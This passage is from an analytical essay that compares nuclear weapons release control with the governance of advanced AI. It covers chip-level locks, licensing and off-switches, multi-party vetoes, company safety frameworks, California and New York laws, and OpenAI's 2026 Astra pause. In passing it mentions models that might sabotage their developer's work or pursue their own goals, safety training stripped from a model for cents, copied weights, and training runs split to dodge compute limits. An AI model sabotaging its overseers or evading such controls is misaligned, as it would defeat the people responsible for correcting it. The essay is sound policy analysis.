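If the yearly risk had been only 0.1 per cent, the chance of such a long run would be about 92 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower risk by only about two to one, so someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should now be about two-thirds confident in the lower one. The record counts heavily against much higher risks, since a yearly risk of 4 per cent would make the chance of such a run less than 4 per cent.

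The risk was surely not the same every year. If most of it fell in ten serious crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of unauthorised use, there would still have been about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten without any. Ten crises are therefore far too few to show whether unauthorised use was avoided through sound control or luck.

The cases give some reason for confidence, because officers who were able to fire did not, even in Cuba, where they were close to war. But leaders often knew less about their own systems than they thought, and some gaps in control lasted for years. Together, the cases suggest that discipline was good but the formal limits were weaker than they looked. No crisis tested whether that discipline would hold after the capital had been destroyed and contact with it lost.

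### What the archives could settle

Felt's orders to the Seventh Fleet and to his air commanders would settle most of the argument about sub-delegation. If those orders passed on the authority to use nuclear weapons, Ellsberg was right, and their dates would show whether Felt acted before or after Eisenhower narrowed the rule. The government could also release the rest of the Joint Chiefs' instructions. Censors removed the responsibilities and procedures, along with three whole pages, from the order to Strategic Air Command that the State Department published.

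For the Minuteman, the Air Force would need to release the rules it used from 1963 to 1977 for handling the unlocking codes. Those rules should show who chose the code, how often it changed and whether crews had it before an order arrived. Releasing them should not endanger the present system, which uses different equipment and codes.

The Okinawa launch crews' logs for 28 October 1962 and the messages sent to the crews that night could confirm Bordne's story or cast serious doubt on it. If the logs are complete and contain no launch order, the story is probably wrong.

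Soviet archives may hold B-59's log and the written orders for its torpedo, which could show whether the captain needed Moscow's permission to use it. The archives are less likely to show what Malinovsky told his commanders before they left for Cuba, because an oral order may have left no record.

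## What nuclear release control suggests for decisions about advanced AI

A nuclear force usually divides release authority, custody and the ability to fire among different people. A company that builds advanced AI has all three. It keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), controls the chips that run it, and decides for itself what to do with the model. Three of its decisions could do serious harm: starting a large training run, in which thousands of chips work together to set the weights; using a powerful model inside the company; and releasing it to others.

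Some researchers propose building locks into the chips to take part of that control away from the companies, and they cite permissive action links as a precedent.

### A lock on the training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests sharing control of a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. The chips would begin a very large job only after every party with a vote had approved it with an unforgeable digital signature. The parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only an extreme danger might justify it.

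The proposal for locks on AI chips describes permissive action links as systems that need several authorised people to unlock a weapon, but that description is closer to the two-person rule. Kennedy's permissive action links moved control up to one person, the president, whereas the proposed chip locks would spread it among several parties.

The Quebec Agreement of 1943 is a closer precedent for a shared veto, but it lasted less than five years, and later US presidents offered allies only consultation. A government that led in AI might be just as unwilling to let a rival block its training runs.

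Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, repeats the comparison with permissive action links and concludes that no government, company or regulator should control the locks alone. Gomes also compares AI oversight with the international inspection of nuclear material, and calls that analogy "functional and institutional, not literal". The comparison with locks should be read with the same caution.

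Giving several parties a veto can also block useful training runs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five approvers independently rejects 60 per cent of harmful runs and 10 per cent of useful ones. If any one of them can veto a run, together they would block about 99 per cent of harmful runs and 41 per cent of useful ones.

| Rule | Harmful runs that go ahead | Useful runs that go ahead |
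|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | 1% | 59% |
| Any three must approve | 32% | 99% |

This resembles the always/never problem, because the stricter rule stops nearly every harmful run but also blocks two useful runs in five. Sastry and colleagues warn that vetoes can block progress even towards the aims they were meant to serve. The approvers would also need to understand the run, but companies keep many of the details secret. If all five approvers relied on the company's own description, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the protection would be weaker than the table suggests.

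### Four hardware designs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second "guarantee" processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world. That processor could sign statements about the chip's work, for instance that a training run had stayed under a limit on computation, without revealing how the model was built. Anyone who tried to open the enclosure would trigger a system that wiped the secret keys and could also destroy the chip, much like the self-disabling weapon that Livermore worked on in the 1960s.

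Owners could use the processor only to prove claims to others, or it could be given rules to enforce. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether the owner, a group of states or someone in between would set those rules. One possible rule would require several states to approve any large new training run.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block would perform some simple but essential part of the chip's work, and would work like this:

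1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and refuses to do its part.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops when nothing is left.

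The chip would stop working unless it kept receiving licences, because nobody could reliably send an "off" signal to chips hidden in an unknown place. Ten thousand blocks enforcing this would take up only about 0.5 per cent of a current high-end chip, and a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. A nuclear weapon's lock, by contrast, gives no further protection once the crew has the code.

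Offline licensing is a simpler version of the same idea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a licence for a fixed amount of computation, a meter that counts the computation the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Each licence would carry a serial number and the chip's identity, so nobody could use it twice or on another chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors.

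Under model locking, chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, so the company could test the finished model but could not release it without a key from an outside body. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the company itself could still misuse the model.

They also collected estimates of how much research three of the designs still needed.

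| Design | Research needed, as estimated by 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Several years | Hard to build, and cannot tell what a result is for |
| Embedded off-switch | No estimate, intended for future chips | Whoever holds the keys can stop the chips |
| Offline licences | Less than a year, if done in firmware | Firmware is easy to tamper with |
| Model locking | One to five years | Does not restrain the company that trained the model |

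As controls on AI, all four exist only as designs. (Firmware is the basic software that runs a chip.) The first weakness in the table would remain even if the hardware worked perfectly. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for security flaws, where the processor could not distinguish a user who meant to repair the flaws from one who meant to exploit them. Nuclear locks avoid this problem because arming a nuclear weapon has only one purpose.

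### Keys, allies and old chips

A person or government with the keys could use them for other purposes. Gomes cites a warning from the researcher Jai Vipra that governments could shut down computing they found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies they did not favour. Attackers might also target the keys. Petrie notes that anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips; General Lemnitzer had much the same fear about the first nuclear locks. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

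Requiring several parties to use the keys together would reduce the danger of misuse, but someone would still have to choose the parties. Petrie does not address that choice. Who held the codes to nuclear locks mattered more than how the locks were designed, and the same is probably true of chips.

Even friendly countries might refuse to buy or use chips that another country could switch off remotely. Gomes cites Lennart Heim, one of the researchers who made the original comparison with nuclear locks, for this view. Pakistan worried about American nuclear locks for the same reason.

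Chips that companies have already bought are another problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are making growing numbers of chips without these mechanisms, so each year of delay leaves more computing power outside any future system. Smuggling adds to the problem. According to Gomes, one network that American authorities broke up in 2025 had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips in about seven months.

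Gomes answers that new rules need to cover only new chips at first, because old chips wear out or become outdated, and that the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals also started with new products. That is reasonable if the danger grows slowly. But the United States took about 14 years to finish fitting locks to tactical weapons that it owned, guarded and could count. AI chips belong to many companies in many countries, and the most capable models change much faster than nuclear arsenals did.

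Governments could also leave the system. Petrie and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show that states would probably keep to an agreement on AI if cheating were detected early enough to leave the cheater no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning a race, an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning were worth less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

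A rough calculation shows why these limits go together. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0, cheating is worth

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

which is almost exactly break-even. A government that valued victory at twice the existing balance would get 1.35 and would cheat. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on what leaders believed about the prize and the danger, and no lock can control that.

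### Who decides now

For the present, the companies decide, under safety frameworks that they write themselves.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at the lower of the framework's two danger levels, "High", needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the higher level, "Critical", also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so the rules cover some models that only OpenAI's own staff use. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and outside release as separate stages with their own safeguards.

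Anthropic's policy has changed more often. Under the rules it adopted in 2024, its chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had reached a danger threshold and whether to release it. According to the change log on Anthropic (2026), a revision in April 2026 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of the company's investors, to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers let the trust examine a decision but not veto it. The company has also promised reports on how its most capable models might sabotage its work or pursue goals of their own, which are dangers even if a model is never released.

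The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a company governance body to accept a written safety case before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. It extends this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

All three companies therefore name who decides, and all cover at least some internal use. But people inside each company make the final decision, and they also judge whether the model has reached the threshold that triggers the stricter rules. Eisenhower's commanders had similar discretion in judging whether an attack was major enough.

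### What the state laws add

Two American state laws now require large developers to explain these arrangements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both laws, which helps explain why the laws leave the decisions with the companies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

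New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Both laws let the public learn how a company says it decides, and let the state punish a company that violates them. Neither law requires an official to approve a particular training run or release. This is roughly the reverse of the nuclear arrangement, in which the government makes the decision and keeps the procedure secret.

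### A threshold crossed over several weeks

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how little a decision about AI resembles a launch order. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and said in a public notice that it "cannot rule out" such abilities. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). No single moment in those weeks was comparable to giving a launch order, because Astra had gained its abilities during training, before anyone was sure it had them.

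OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped some research systems after a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold as of 18 August.

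The pause is evidence that a company can stop for safety reasons at considerable cost, and that it can make an unwelcome judgement about its own model. It also shows how much depended on OpenAI, which set the threshold, ran the tests and chose the length of the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company then began rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the levels imagined in it. There was also a dispute about who was applying the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report, denied by OpenAI, that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July.

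Other thresholds are no easier to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

Compliance with a limit on computation would be easier to measure. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so regulators would have to keep revising the limit. A company might also split one large run into several that each stay below it.

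### The case that the lesson doesn't carry over

Nuclear control works within a state that has a monopoly on its own weapons, so if a president decides not to fire, no competing American firm can fire instead. An AI company that holds back may only lose its place to a rival. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. GovAI describes the February 2026 version as substantially changed. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause "even if not required" by the policy, which implies that pausing had become at least partly voluntary. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

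Custody also gives less control over a file than over a bomb. Truman could control the bombs by deciding who held them, because a bomb can only be in one place. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can make copies, and nobody can recall them. Users can also remove the safety training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a commercial model with ten examples for less than 20 cents.

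Outside inspection of AI is also harder. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation. They would see only racks of machines, and nothing as obvious as the bomb under a foreign aircraft that was visible to the congressmen who toured NATO bases in 1960.

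Because of these differences, nuclear hardware and nuclear law cannot simply be applied to AI. The differences matter most for small, frequent changes to models, where requiring a formal order for each step would either stop work or make signing the orders a routine.

### The case that it does

Control over nuclear weapons weakened mostly because of routine exceptions and safeguards that existed only on paper. AI companies can make the same mistakes even if their systems are nothing like nuclear weapons.

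One lesson is that rules should name the decisions they cover. In 1955, airmen could load the largest bombs without any official "transfer of custody". Likewise, a company whose rules begin at "release" could use a dangerous model for much of its internal work without ever triggering them. The rules should state which steps need approval, including internal use and access to the weights, and name the person who gives it. Anthropic did some of this in 2024, when it planned to require more than one person to authorise access to weights, as in the two-person rule for nuclear weapons.

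Recording exceptions is the easiest nuclear lesson to apply. Anthropic has published several of its own shortfalls, including evaluations finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its change log also shows that in May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude sophisticated insiders. Outsiders may object to that change, but they can find it, whereas Congress could not find out that the Pentagon had put complete nuclear weapons on allied aircraft.

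But a company can list only the exceptions it has noticed. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. It widened the monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. An outside inspector might have asked about the gap sooner, as the Joint Committee did about NATO's bombs.

The lack of physical traces makes such inspection harder but not hopeless. As a first step, Gomes proposes that chips produce a signed record of every training run above a certain size, stating the amount of computation and identifying the hardware. Inspectors could compare these records with the company's account. The records would not prevent any training, but they would require far less agreement between governments than a shared veto. Inspectors would also need to interview staff and examine internal logs,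 since a record of computation reveals little about how a company uses the finished model.

Nuclear experience also suggests treating the power to stop differently from the power to start. An officer with advance permission to use nuclear weapons could start a war by mistake, whereas mistakenly pausing a training run wastes money and time. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if the monitoring system reports a likely serious breach and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas under the order to the Atlantic commander, silence from Washington could count as evidence of an attack. A company can safely give many people the power to stop a model, provided it does not punish them for false alarms.

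The main argument for letting one person decide is lack of time, which hardly applies to starting an AI system. A company can usually wait days or weeks before a large training run or a release, and OpenAI survived a two-week pause. Waiting for a second or third signature would therefore do little harm, except where a rival was about to gain an irreversible advantage.

Publishing a model's weights is the decision that most resembles firing a missile, because it happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone. It is also the easiest decision to put under joint control, because the company can wait if one of the people who must agree is ill, travelling or unconvinced.
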